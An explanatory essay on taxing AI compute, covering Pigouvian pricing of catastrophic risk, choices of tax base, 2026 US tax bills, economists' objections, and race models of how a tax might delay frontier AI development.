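# Taxing AI compute to price risk, fund safety research and slow the race

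## What a tax on AI compute is

A tax on AI compute is a charge that rises with the computing power, or "compute", that a company buys or uses for artificial intelligence. Compute can mean either the chips or the arithmetic they carry out, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A government could collect the tax when someone buys chips, when a data centre rents them out, or when a developer uses them to train a model. Some supporters want developers to pay for the dangers their systems create for everyone else, want money for research into making AI safe, or hope to slow companies that are racing to build stronger systems. Others, including most of the American politicians who took up AI taxes in 2026, are concerned with jobs and public revenue.

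### Pricing a harm

Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that a market goes wrong when the people who decide on an activity do not bear all its costs. Economists now call a cost that falls on others and isn't reflected in the price an externality. (Benefits can be externalities too, as when a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door.) A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

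Suppose a dye works stands upstream of a fishery. The first tonne of dye it makes in a week brings $100 of profit, the second $80, the third $60, the fourth $40 and the fifth $20; a sixth would bring nothing. Every tonne kills $50 worth of fish. Left alone, the works makes five tonnes and earns $300, while the fishery loses $250. The fourth and fifth tonnes are the trouble, since they earn $60 between them and cost the fishery $100. Now charge the works $50 a tonne. It stops at three. Its profit before tax is $240, the fishery loses $150, and the two sides together are $90 ahead where they used to be $50 ahead. (The $150 of tax only moves money from the works to the state, so it does not change that sum.)

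The tax doesn't forbid anything, so the works still kills some fish, because the first three tonnes of dye are worth more than the fish they kill. The result also depends on someone knowing the $50 figure. If the state had guessed $30, the works would have kept making the fourth tonne.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, count catastrophic risks from advanced AI among the technology's externalities, such as people losing control of AI systems or someone using a model to build a biological weapon. The company that trains a frontier model (one among the most capable) keeps the profit, while the risk falls on all of society and on later generations. The threat of bankruptcy can't make the company fully account for that risk, because the harm in these scenarios is far larger than everything the company has to lose.

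A tax is harder to justify for AI compute than in the example of the fish. Someone can count the fish that die each week, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, so the tax would have to price a probability multiplied by a loss. Faivre and Cen themselves call the probability and the expected harm inherently speculative. They add that the possibility of disaster already burdens society through fear and precaution. That may be true, but it doesn't help much in setting a tax rate, because there is no reason to think that fear rises in proportion to FLOP.

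### Compute as a handle for policy

Nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly, so the tax has to apply to something measurable that rises with it. Developers build AI systems from three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the one governments can control. Compute runs on chips, which are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and one person's use of them leaves no less for others.

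Sastry and colleagues list four properties that follow from this. Compute is *detectable*, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is *excludable*, because a supplier can prevent a buyer from getting chips, which is much harder to do with an algorithm. It is *quantifiable*, because companies can report how much they use and inspectors can verify the figure. It also has a *concentrated supply chain*, in which a small number of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The last two properties are probably the most useful to a tax collector, since they provide a quantity to tax and a small number of places to collect the tax. Some of the bookkeeping already exists, because cloud companies often bill customers by the chip-hour.

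With a base like that a tax looks like an obvious proposal, yet Sastry and colleagues go another way when they discuss how a government might change the overall pace of AI. They work through two instruments, both of which limit quantity. One is a legal quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. The other is a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most or all of the best chips at market price and then release them at a rate of its choosing. In their illustration the reserve reviews the evidence every six months, and might decide that buyers get half of what they ordered while it holds the other half until at least the next review. Taxation comes into their discussion of pace only as a way to speed AI up, through tax support for chipmakers. (The "safety tax" that some AI researchers mention is something else again: the extra cost of building a system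 safely.)

They do not recommend either instrument, and they say that society rarely gives policymakers the power to set the pace of a whole technical field. But a quota is similar to a tax. They point out that a quota would probably raise the price of compute, and would do the most harm to those who already struggle to afford it. A tax raises the price directly and lets the market determine the quantity, and the treasury collects the proceeds.

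### What the tax could fall on

Lawmakers designing such a tax would have to choose a taxpayer and a base, the thing they measure and tax. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University survey of options, groups AI taxes by who pays them. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof divides the industry into layers and asks which layer each risk comes from. Combining the two gives the following candidates.

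| Tax base | Who would pay | What it covers | Link to risk from more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Data-centre operators; importers and exporters | Every use of AI chips | Indirect and broad |
| Data-centre capacity | Operators, owners and cloud providers | Training, experiments and everyday use, often with non-AI computing too | Indirect and broad |
| R&D compute | The developer | Experiments, failed runs and final training runs | Close |
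| A single training run | The developer | The run that produces the finished model | Close but narrow |
| Inference (running a finished model for users) | AI companies or their business customers | Use of existing models | Weak |

Whoever is legally required to pay a tax may not be the one who bears its cost. A cloud company would pass much of a data-centre tax on to its customers, who would in turn pass much of it on to theirs. Faivre and Cen observe that a corrective tax can still work in this case, because higher prices for customers reduce demand for the activity that causes the harm.

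The right tax base for addressing risk depends on where the risk comes from. According to felipecalerof, misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) and catastrophic misuse come mostly from more capable models, and much less from wider use of models already on sale. On that view, a tax on inference targets the wrong activity. Faivre and Cen make a similar point about taxing customers' purchases of tokens, the small chunks of text or other data that models process and providers bill for. Such a tax would leave the training of new models largely untaxed. But a tax on use would also slow development somewhat, as felipecalerof concedes, because revenue from users pays for the next model.

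Chip and data-centre taxes have the opposite fault, because they cover much more than frontier training. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had under half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had 10% to 15%. Likely users of the rest include smaller companies' language models, the recommender systems behind social media feeds, and models for biology or robotics. A carbon tax does not have this problem in the same form, because a tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, as felipecalerof notes, while a FLOP in a frontier laboratory is not interchangeable with one in a start-up. The broad taxes may become better targeted over time, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. In a deliberately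 naive projection by Epoch AI, their combined share rises from a fifth of the total to about four fifths within five years.

A tax on the compute a developer uses to create new models could cover only the final run that produces a model, or all R&D compute. felipecalerof prefers the wider base, arguing that most progress in algorithms comes from experiments and that final runs use only about a tenth of R&D compute.

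The figure of a tenth comes from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. Epoch AI based this on reports of OpenAI's total compute bill and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The figure therefore rests mainly on one laboratory in one year, a weakness that felipecalerof acknowledges. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, have since added two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the stock market. They put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax spent far less on R&D compute than OpenAI, $216 million and $141 million respectively, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without the training of one family of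 models.

These percentages are shares of spending, but a tax might be based on FLOP. Denain and Wu warn that final runs tend to use chips more fully than experiments do. If final runs got twice as much arithmetic out of each dollar, for instance, a tenth of the spending would be about 18% of the FLOP. Still, even on MiniMax's figure, a tax on final runs alone would leave more than three quarters of R&D compute spending untaxed.

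A tax on the wider base is harder to enforce. A final training run is one enormous job that a company would struggle to disguise. R&D compute is spread across many smaller jobs, and felipecalerof admits that some of them, such as generating synthetic training data, are hard to classify. Tax inspectors could subtract a company's inference compute from its total, but a dishonest company could then label its experiments as inference.

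Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the risks of large models with taxes on windfall or excess profits rather than on compute. They call size thresholds based on training compute brittle, because companies would restructure to stay just below them. They accept that a profits tax does not make the next dangerous step more expensive than a harmless one. Their objection applies more to thresholds than to taxing compute as such. A tax on every FLOP would leave no threshold to stay below, but it would also fall on small users. To spare them, felipecalerof's version starts only above a certain scale.

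### Three aims and the bills of 2026

A tax meant to *correct risk* should be charged close to the dangerous activity, at a rate that rises with the estimated harm. If it works, the activity shrinks and so does the revenue. A charge of more than $100 a tonne would close the dye works and raise nothing. A tax meant to *raise revenue*, for safety research or the general budget, works better on something that doesn't shrink much when taxed, and company profits may serve as well as compute. A tax meant to *slow job loss* should fall on the use of AI in place of workers, which suggests taxing inference. One tax can do a little of each, but a government that wants steady revenue from compute has a reason to want developers to keep buying it.

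Most current proposals are about revenue or jobs. Ramzanali's list of purposes includes raising public revenue, making companies pay their fair share, and addressing layoffs, speculative investment, concentrated power and the burdens that data centres place on their neighbours. It does not include reducing catastrophic risk.

Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August, and it went to two committees. Large AI companies would pay either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5% and rise if unemployment goes higher. The money would pay for public jobs.

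Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June. It is formally an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity", but in substance companies would hand over half of their shares to a public fund that could make yearly payments to Americans, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The amount a company owes would not depend on how much compute it uses.

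Senator Ron Wyden's plan is closer to a compute tax, because data-centre operators would pay it. Wyden proposed the tax in August and released draft text on 23 October, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). The revenue would help displaced workers, and the same package would take away several of data centres' tax breaks. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

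The federal bills will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Faivre and Cen point out that taxes have a procedural advantage over most AI regulation, because the Senate can pass them by simple majority under its budget rules. They still need that majority, though, and Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) found little momentum behind AI bills of any kind in June. Republicans were mostly wary, although Senator Josh Hawley called the push for a tax "not bad". Senator Mike Rounds argued that if you tax AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", and that China would likely benefit. People who want the tax for safety reasons would welcome a slowdown, as long as AI work really slowed and did not just move elsewhere.

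## The case for taxing compute, and economists' objections

A company can fear an AI catastrophe and still move too fast, because other people bear most of the risk that its speed adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs racing to build systems that outperform human scientists. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three hope to gain, so each lab bears about a third of the risk it adds for the group, and none of them counts losses outside the industry. In Gan's main example, competition for commercial leadership speeds the labs up even more than this does. A compute tax would charge each lab for the risk it imposes on others.

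### Charging for the size of a training run

Two entrants in a 2023 hackathon on slowing AI wrote the idea down as a formula. It multiplies a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) by the bytes of data the model learns from:

*fee = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − allowance*

If the result is below zero, the developer owes nothing. The allowance exempts small models from the tax. The rate can differ between kinds of data, since images take up far more bytes than text.

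To show what a rate might look like, the entrants set the allowance at zero and chose a tax of $1 billion for a model of ChatGPT's size, which they took to be 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. Multiplying the two gives about 7.9 × 10²⁴ parameter-bytes, so the rate is 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter-byte. They calculated that the developer of a model that detects skin cancer in photographs, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, would owe $0.73. The $1 billion tax was about 200 times their figure for the cost of the large model's training run, and would probably have stopped most developers.

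The formula also covers further training of an existing model. The developer calculates the fee on all the data the model has ever been trained on, then subtracts the fee on the earlier data. Training the 175-billion-parameter model on another 5 TB of text would therefore cost $111 million. If there is an allowance, the subtraction prevents developers from claiming it repeatedly. With a $100 million allowance, a developer who trains on all 45 TB at once owes $900 million. If each run were charged separately, the developer could split the job into nine runs of 5 TB, claim the allowance nine times and owe only $100 million. With the running total, the nine bills still add up to $900 million.

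The entrants called this a data tax, but it is close to a tax on training compute, because the arithmetic in a training run rises roughly in step with parameters times data. The match has loosened since 2023, because many models now use only a fraction of their parameters on each piece of text, and much of training now uses the models' own output. The 45 TB figure is also doubtful. Faivre and Cen put the training data of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, at about 240 billion unique tokens, or only around 1 TB of text. The larger figure appears to be the raw text before filtering. A tax authority would have to specify whether it was taxing raw or filtered data, or else tax FLOP directly.

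In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, posted the same year under the name thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also wanted to tax training. Like felipecalerof, Mowshowitz sees more danger in training than in use. The post answers a suggestion to tax each request that software sends to a language model, in order to discourage people from leaving models running in unsupervised loops. Mowshowitz thought this tax would backfire, because with a fixed charge per request, a customer does better to send one request to a very powerful model than twenty to a small one. That gives developers another reason to build the most powerful model they can.

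A tax on training is also easier to enforce than a tax on use. To tax use properly, inspectors would have to know whether any computer was running a language model, even open-source software on a student's laptop. With a tax on training, inspectors who missed the training run could still ask for proof of payment once the model was in use.

Mowshowitz would make the tax rise faster than the size of the training run. The hackathon entrants considered this but preferred a proportional fee. A steep schedule only works if the government knows which size is dangerous. Suppose the tax makes models of that size unaffordable, and someone then finds a way to get the same abilities from half the parameters. A proportional fee would fall by half and remain very large, while an exponential one might fall by a factor of a million.

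### What the rate should be

The $1 billion in the formula is only an illustration. Setting a rate that matched the harm would require estimating the loss and how much each run adds to its probability.

The size of the loss is easier to estimate than its probability. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, the lives of some 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If a training run raises the chance of killing all of them by one in a million, the expected harm is $3.4 billion, several times what OpenAI spent on all the final runs of its released models in 2024. If the increase is one in a billion, the expected harm is $3.4 million, and a frontier developer would hardly notice the tax. No experiment can show a tax authority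 which probability is closer to the truth. People also disagree about the size of the loss, which is larger if the calculation includes the rest of the world or future generations, and smaller if the likely disasters fall short of extinction.

Faivre and Cen suggest that a government can deliberately set the tax below the estimated harm. A low tax corrects only part of the harm, but it distorts the market less and still raises some money. This advice is hard to apply because there is no agreed estimate of the harm. A government could also start with a small tax and raise it until developers changed their plans, though the rate would reflect a political decision about how fast AI should develop.

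Jones's own question is how much society should spend on making AI safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

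Those figures assume that the spending works, so Jones built a model in which it might not. The main case has a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, giving no weight to future generations. It was worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of the runs. In another 33%, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending reduced it too little. Both percentages depend on the ranges Jones picked, and nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk.

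None of this gives a tax rate, because a corrective tax depends on how much danger a unit of compute adds. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI, and the spending the model recommends depends on how much danger a dollar of safety work removes. If safety research were useless, that recommended spending would fall to zero, but the case for the tax would be as strong as before. Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, but leaves the question open.

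### Paying for oversight and safety research

A tax set at the wrong rate still brings in money. Faivre and Cen argue that AI laws depend on inspectors, auditors and testing methods that nobody has properly paid for. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced models. Congress can change this funding every year, whereas a tax on the industry would bring in revenue without an annual vote. Tobacco is a precedent, as fees on manufacturers help pay for federal regulation.

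Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much a compute tax might raise. In November 2026 the company, which sells most of the world's AI chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and the news agency Xinhua put the data-centre share at about 93%. That is roughly $108 billion a quarter, or $430 billion a year. A 10% levy on those sales would raise about $43 billion a year if buyers changed nothing, or about $34 billion if they bought a fifth fewer chips. Either sum is thousands of times CAISI's budget, but $43 billion is only about 0.15% of American GDP, well short of the 1% that most of Jones's runs support.

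Faivre and Cen note that legislators can spend the revenue from a tax on anything unless a law reserves it for a stated purpose, such as safety research (earmarking). But earmarked money stays reserved for that purpose even when needs change. California compromised in 2016, when it raised its tobacco tax and earmarked only part of the proceeds for public programmes, including teaching schoolchildren about tobacco.

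Safety research probably could not use $43 billion a year well. Faivre and Cen point out that governments already struggle to compete with companies for AI specialists, and a sudden increase in funding would partly go to raising salaries. More computing power for safety work would help, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning happens without dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Under that assumption, five times the compute makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. In a scenario where racing labs face a 75% chance of catastrophe, making every lab devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance to 53.6%. If the labs all slowed to the pace that is best for them as a group, it would fall to 4.1%.

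A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), gets a similar result by moving compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario. These figures are illustrations based on assumed returns, and they concern compute inside the labs, whereas a public fund might spend its money on quite different things. Still, a fall of 24 percentage points would be very valuable. The results support spending much more than CAISI's $10 million, but they also give reason to doubt that this spending could replace slowing down.

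The tax could also discourage the safety research it is meant to fund, since that research needs compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models identical developers who split their compute between improving a system's performance and making it safe. When compute becomes more expensive, they cut back on both. Whether that helps depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. More expensive compute then makes disaster less likely if a 1% gain in performance lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by more than 1%, and more likely if it lowers them by less than 1%. A government could exempt safety work, but companies would then have a reason to label other work as safety work. It would probably do better to tax all research compute alike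 and use some of the revenue to buy computing time for outside safety researchers.

### Taxing a productive input

Most economists who have written against a compute tax had jobs and revenue in mind, but their objections also apply to compute taxes with other aims. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, begins with Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's 1971 result that a government raising revenue should tax final consumption and leave production as efficient as possible. If it taxes an input, firms switch to less efficient methods to use less of it, and total output falls. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting, medical imaging and fraud detection, so the tax would make all of them more expensive. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, adds that such a tax accumulates at each stage of production, so the hidden tax on a product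 depends on how many stages it went through.

Chips and data centres are also capital. Albrecht argues that when investors can easily put their money elsewhere, a tax on capital lowers wages, because workers have fewer and worse tools.

Albrecht then applies Pigou's argument to benefits as well as harms. Companies that make or use chips may create benefits for others that they can't charge for. Manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more, which benefits later buyers. Cheap compute also lets people invent things the chipmaker never thought of, as happened with steam and electricity. If these benefits outweigh the harms, the right policy is a subsidy. Albrecht doesn't recommend one, partly because Nvidia may already keep most of the gains from its own experience. Albrecht also distrusts arguments from externalities, since anyone can assert that AI is wonderful or that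 it will kill us.

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, focuses on lost growth. Official projections put American productivity growth at 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035, but it often exceeded 3% in the 1960s. After ten years at 3%, workers would produce about 17% more per hour than after ten years at 1.4%. ITIF expects AI to supply much of any such improvement, and thinks a tax would hold back small firms most and send investment abroad. The losses might include lives as well as income. Jones cites his earlier finding that fairly large existential risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

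Supporters of a tax on risk have a good answer to the first of these objections. Diamond and Mirrlees were concerned with raising revenue. Albrecht leans on Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, who say in their first footnote that they leave aside taxes meant to correct externalities, including existential risk. Their own list of lessons for today's economy includes taxing harmful externalities, which they say can make it more efficient. The dye works shows why. Dye is an input to cloth, yet charging for the dead fish left the works and the fishery better off between them. (Korinek holds an unpaid advisory post at Anthropic, as Korinek and Lockwood, in *Future tax policy*, disclose; the company had no part in the analysis.)

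The answer works only for a tax that corrects a harm. Albrecht is right that a government that just wants money for safety research has less damaging ways to raise it, such as a broad tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt purchases by businesses, which leaves most productive uses untaxed.

The argument about benefits to others is harder to dismiss, because a corrective tax ought to equal the harm minus those benefits. Supporters can reply that the harms and benefits mostly come from different activities. Weather forecasting and fraud detection do not need the largest training runs, and under the hackathon formula the tax on the skin-cancer model is 73 cents. A tax with a high threshold would therefore spare most of Albrecht's examples. It would also ease his worry that no law can define taxable compute without either inviting companies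 to relabel their work or taxing everything with a processor. But a drug company may well rely on a general-purpose model from one of those very large runs, and would pay more for it or wait longer.

A country can catch up later on income postponed by slower growth, but extinction is permanent. Delay also does permanent harm when patients die waiting for a treatment. How much delay is worth accepting depends on the size of the risk, and the economists have no better estimates of that than the people they are criticising.

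### Revenue against restraint

Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* (Tax Policy Center) that a corrective tax loses revenue as it succeeds, an objection that applies even if the harm is real. By the same logic, a tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. They add that the base of a tax on training compute shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

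Raising revenue and slowing purchases conflict only above the tax rate that raises the most money, as the Nvidia figures illustrate. Suppose that every ten percentage points of tax reduce chip purchases by a tenth of their original $430 billion. A 10% tax then raises about $39 billion and cuts purchases by a tenth. A 90% tax raises the same amount but cuts purchases by nine tenths. Revenue peaks at about $108 billion with a 50% tax, which halves purchases. Up to that rate, a higher tax both raises more money and slows buying more. Beyond it, a government has to choose between the two. If buyers cared less about price, a tax could raise a great deal and slow purchases very little, as Gordon and Patel expect. If they cared more, even a modest tax would reduce purchases substantially, and revenue would peak at a lower rate.

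The conflict is much worse for a treasury than for a safety budget. Michel notes that even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending, with no change in behaviour, would not cover the federal deficit. Safety research needs far less. Even the 90% tax in the example, with the chip market almost gone, would raise nearly 4,000 times what CAISI could receive in 2026. An agency funded by the tax would still be exposed to years of low revenue, so a law could guarantee it a fixed sum and let the treasury absorb the fluctuations.

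## The case that a tax would not slow the race

An early reader of the hackathon formula objected that the risk from AI doesn't rise in proportion to the number of companies training models. The first company to train a model beyond the current frontier adds a great deal of risk, and a company that later trains a similar model adds less. A carbon tax can sensibly charge a thousand motorists a thousand times as much as one because they do about a thousand times as much damage to the climate. But charging someone $1 billion to build another ChatGPT doesn't improve safety once a stronger model is on the market.

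The reader suggested a levy that moves with the frontier. A developer would owe nothing on a model smaller than, say, 30% of the size of the largest existing one, and would pay in proportion to the excess above that threshold. This would spare companies well behind the frontier, but the first company to reach a new size would pay only modestly more than the next. Suppose the largest model has size 50 and a company trains one of size 100. The threshold is 15, so the company pays on 85. The threshold then rises to 30, so a second company that trains a model of size 100 pays on 70. The first company has paid only about a fifth more than the second. If the threshold were the full size of the largest model, the first company would pay on 50 and the second would pay nothing, which would give every company a reason to let a rival go first.

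Imitators may make the race more dangerous, though. In Gan's race model, every extra lab is one more rival to win customers from, so all the labs put more of their compute into research. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. The whole increase comes from faster racing, because in the model the number of labs does not change the danger that the industry as a whole poses at any given research effort.

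The reader also doubted that a price was the right tool for so few companies. Probably fewer than five could win a race to human-level AI, and perhaps twenty could affect it. A tax is attractive when a government faces millions of polluters and can't examine each one. A government can examine twenty developers individually, so the reader would make them get permission from an international body before training a model above a set size.

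### How much time a tax buys

A commenter on *Updating my AI timelines*, a December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would delay human-level AI by only months, because "effective compute" was doubling more than once a year. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

The arithmetic is simple if developers' budgets are fixed. At a tax rate *t*, the same money buys 1/(1 + *t*) as much compute. Developers still reach any given level of effective compute, but later, once growth has made up the shortfall:

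*delay = D × log₂(1 + t)*

Here *D* is the time effective compute takes to double. Gan assumes that physical compute alone doubles every six months, and algorithms are improving too, so *D* is probably shorter. One group of forecasters puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, released 29 months earlier. That is a little over 13 doublings, or one every 2.2 months. The 10,000 figure is an estimate from a forecasting model, and nobody can measure effective compute directly.

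| Tax | Compute a fixed budget buys | Delay if *D* is 6 months | Delay if *D* is 2.2 months | Delay in Gan's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.8 months | 0.3 months | 0.5 months |
| 100% | 50% | 6 months | 2.2 months | 4.1 months |
| 300% | 25% | 12 months | 4.4 months | 8.6 months |
| 9,900% | 1% | 40 months | 15 months | 33 months |

The last column applies Gan's formula for the final stretch of AI development, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. This stretch takes 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute behind it, so halving compute cuts the pace to 71% of full speed. The bottom row is included because another participant in the LessWrong thread saw a more than 10% chance that governments would one day cut the largest developers' effective compute by over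 99%, though a tax would have to be extraordinary to do that.

Probably the most damaging point, from a further reply in the thread, is that a constant tax delays developers only once. They lose their six months and then advance as fast as before. The tax has to keep rising to slow them down permanently. Stretching *D* from six months to twelve would require 1 + *t* to double every year, so a tax that started at zero would reach 100% after one year, 300% after two and 3,100% after five. If *D* is 2.2 months instead, doubling it would require 1 + *t* to grow almost sevenfold every year.

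All of this assumes fixed budgets. If a 1% rise in price cuts purchases by *η*%, the delay in the formula is multiplied by *η*. Investors who are determined to win might increase the budgets, and if *η* were one half, a 100% tax would cause a delay of three months instead of six. Or they might decide that the returns no longer justify the cost and invest less, which would lengthen the delay.

A tax could also either slow or speed up algorithmic research. Experiments need compute, so having fewer chips should slow progress on algorithms and add to the delay. But expensive compute also rewards people who find ways to use less of it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American limits on chip exports had this effect on the Chinese company DeepSeek, which matched frontier models at a fraction of the usual cost. If a tax led developers everywhere to look for similar savings,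 it would offset part of the slowdown it caused.

One participant in the thread thought a delay of a few months was worth having, and Gan's model supports that view. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66% if all three labs halve their research compute, and to 47% under the best common rule that delays them by no more than a year. These are large gains, but they depend on the assumption that safety researchers learn as much in an early month as in a late one. felipecalerof thinks they learn most in a "critical window", when systems are close to the dangerous abilities but don't have them yet. Suppose the window spans a sixteenfold increase in effective compute, and *D* is six months. Developers pass through the window in 24 months, with or without a constant tax that began years before. If a 100% tax begins when they are halfway through, they take 30 months.

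### Whether dearer compute makes a race safer

Developers who buy less compute may also cut back on safety. Jensen and colleagues work out when this would leave everyone worse off. (The "safety tax" in their title is not a levy.) Two identical developers buy compute at a price *r* per unit. Each uses an amount *Xₚ* to improve performance, *p*, and an amount *Xₛ* to improve safety, *s*:

*p = B · Xₚᵝ*

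*s = A · Xₛᵅ · p⁻ᶿ*

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developers are. An extra 1% of safety compute raises *s* by *α*%, and an extra 1% of performance compute raises *p* by *β*%. The term *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as systems improve, so 1% more performance lowers *s* by *θ*%.

*s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the two developers' total performance. The winner collects a prize unless either developer causes a disaster, in which case both suffer a loss. Each developer chooses *Xₚ* and *Xₛ* to maximize its expected payoff after paying for compute, given what the other does.

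Now let a tax raise *r*, and suppose both developers respond by multiplying all their compute by some fraction *c*. Putting the first equation into the second shows that *s* is multiplied by *c* to the power *α* − *θβ*. If that power is negative, using less compute improves the odds. This is the reasoning behind the paper's Claim 1, that a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. (The paper's introduction words the condition differently, but the algebra supports Claim 1.)

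When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the threshold is *θ* = 1. Suppose each developer starts with four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 64%. The tax then makes both halve their compute. If *θ* is 2, the odds improve to 5.7 to one and the chance rises to 72%. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds worsen to 3.4 to one and the chance falls to 59%. If *θ* is 1, the odds and the chance stay the same.

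Nobody knows the value of *θ* for systems more capable than today's. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but that seems weak evidence for how hard it will be to control a system that outperforms human scientists. They also checked their claims by computer at many combinations of values but did not prove them. In their model, no developer can enter or leave the race, and nobody spends the revenue from the higher price. A tax could therefore do better than the model predicts if it drove out a weak competitor or paid for safety research.

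In the same contest, if you leave out disasters and safety, each of the two developers does best by spending *β*/4 of the prize on compute, or an eighth if *β* is 0.5. That amount doesn't depend on the price of compute, so if the price doubles, they buy half as much. Developers in a race can therefore still respond to the price, and the fixed budgets assumed in the table are a reasonable first guess. But budgets would rise with the size of the prize, and a constant tax would not stop that.

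A tax set by Pigou's rule might still leave much of the racing in place. Gan calculates what would happen if each of three labs took full account of the danger its research poses to all of them while still competing for customers. A perfectly set tax on the risk to the other labs would have this effect, though Gan doesn't present it as a tax. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 33%, compared with 6% under a single rule for all the labs. In Gan's milder scenario, it falls from 25% to about 8%, compared with about 4%. The gap remains because a lab that arrives early takes customers from its rivals, so it has a reason to hurry even though the industry gains nothing. A higher tax could offset that too, and the tax would need to be higher anyway to cover losses to everyone outside the industry.

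A tax does have one advantage over voluntary restraint: it applies to every lab in the country at once. In Gan's model of three labs, if one lab alone slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the other two reduce research only from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls about a quarter as much as it would if all three slowed to that pace.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when companies would hold back without any government involvement. Two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, becomes possible whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. In the equilibria they mainly study, both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, full-speed racing is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can restrain each other. In between,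 either can happen. Developing faster costs nothing in this model, so the model can't show directly what a tax would do, but it suggests that a tax matters least where the danger is most obvious. Faster progress on safety also makes restraint easier to sustain, which favours spending the revenue on safety research, although even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

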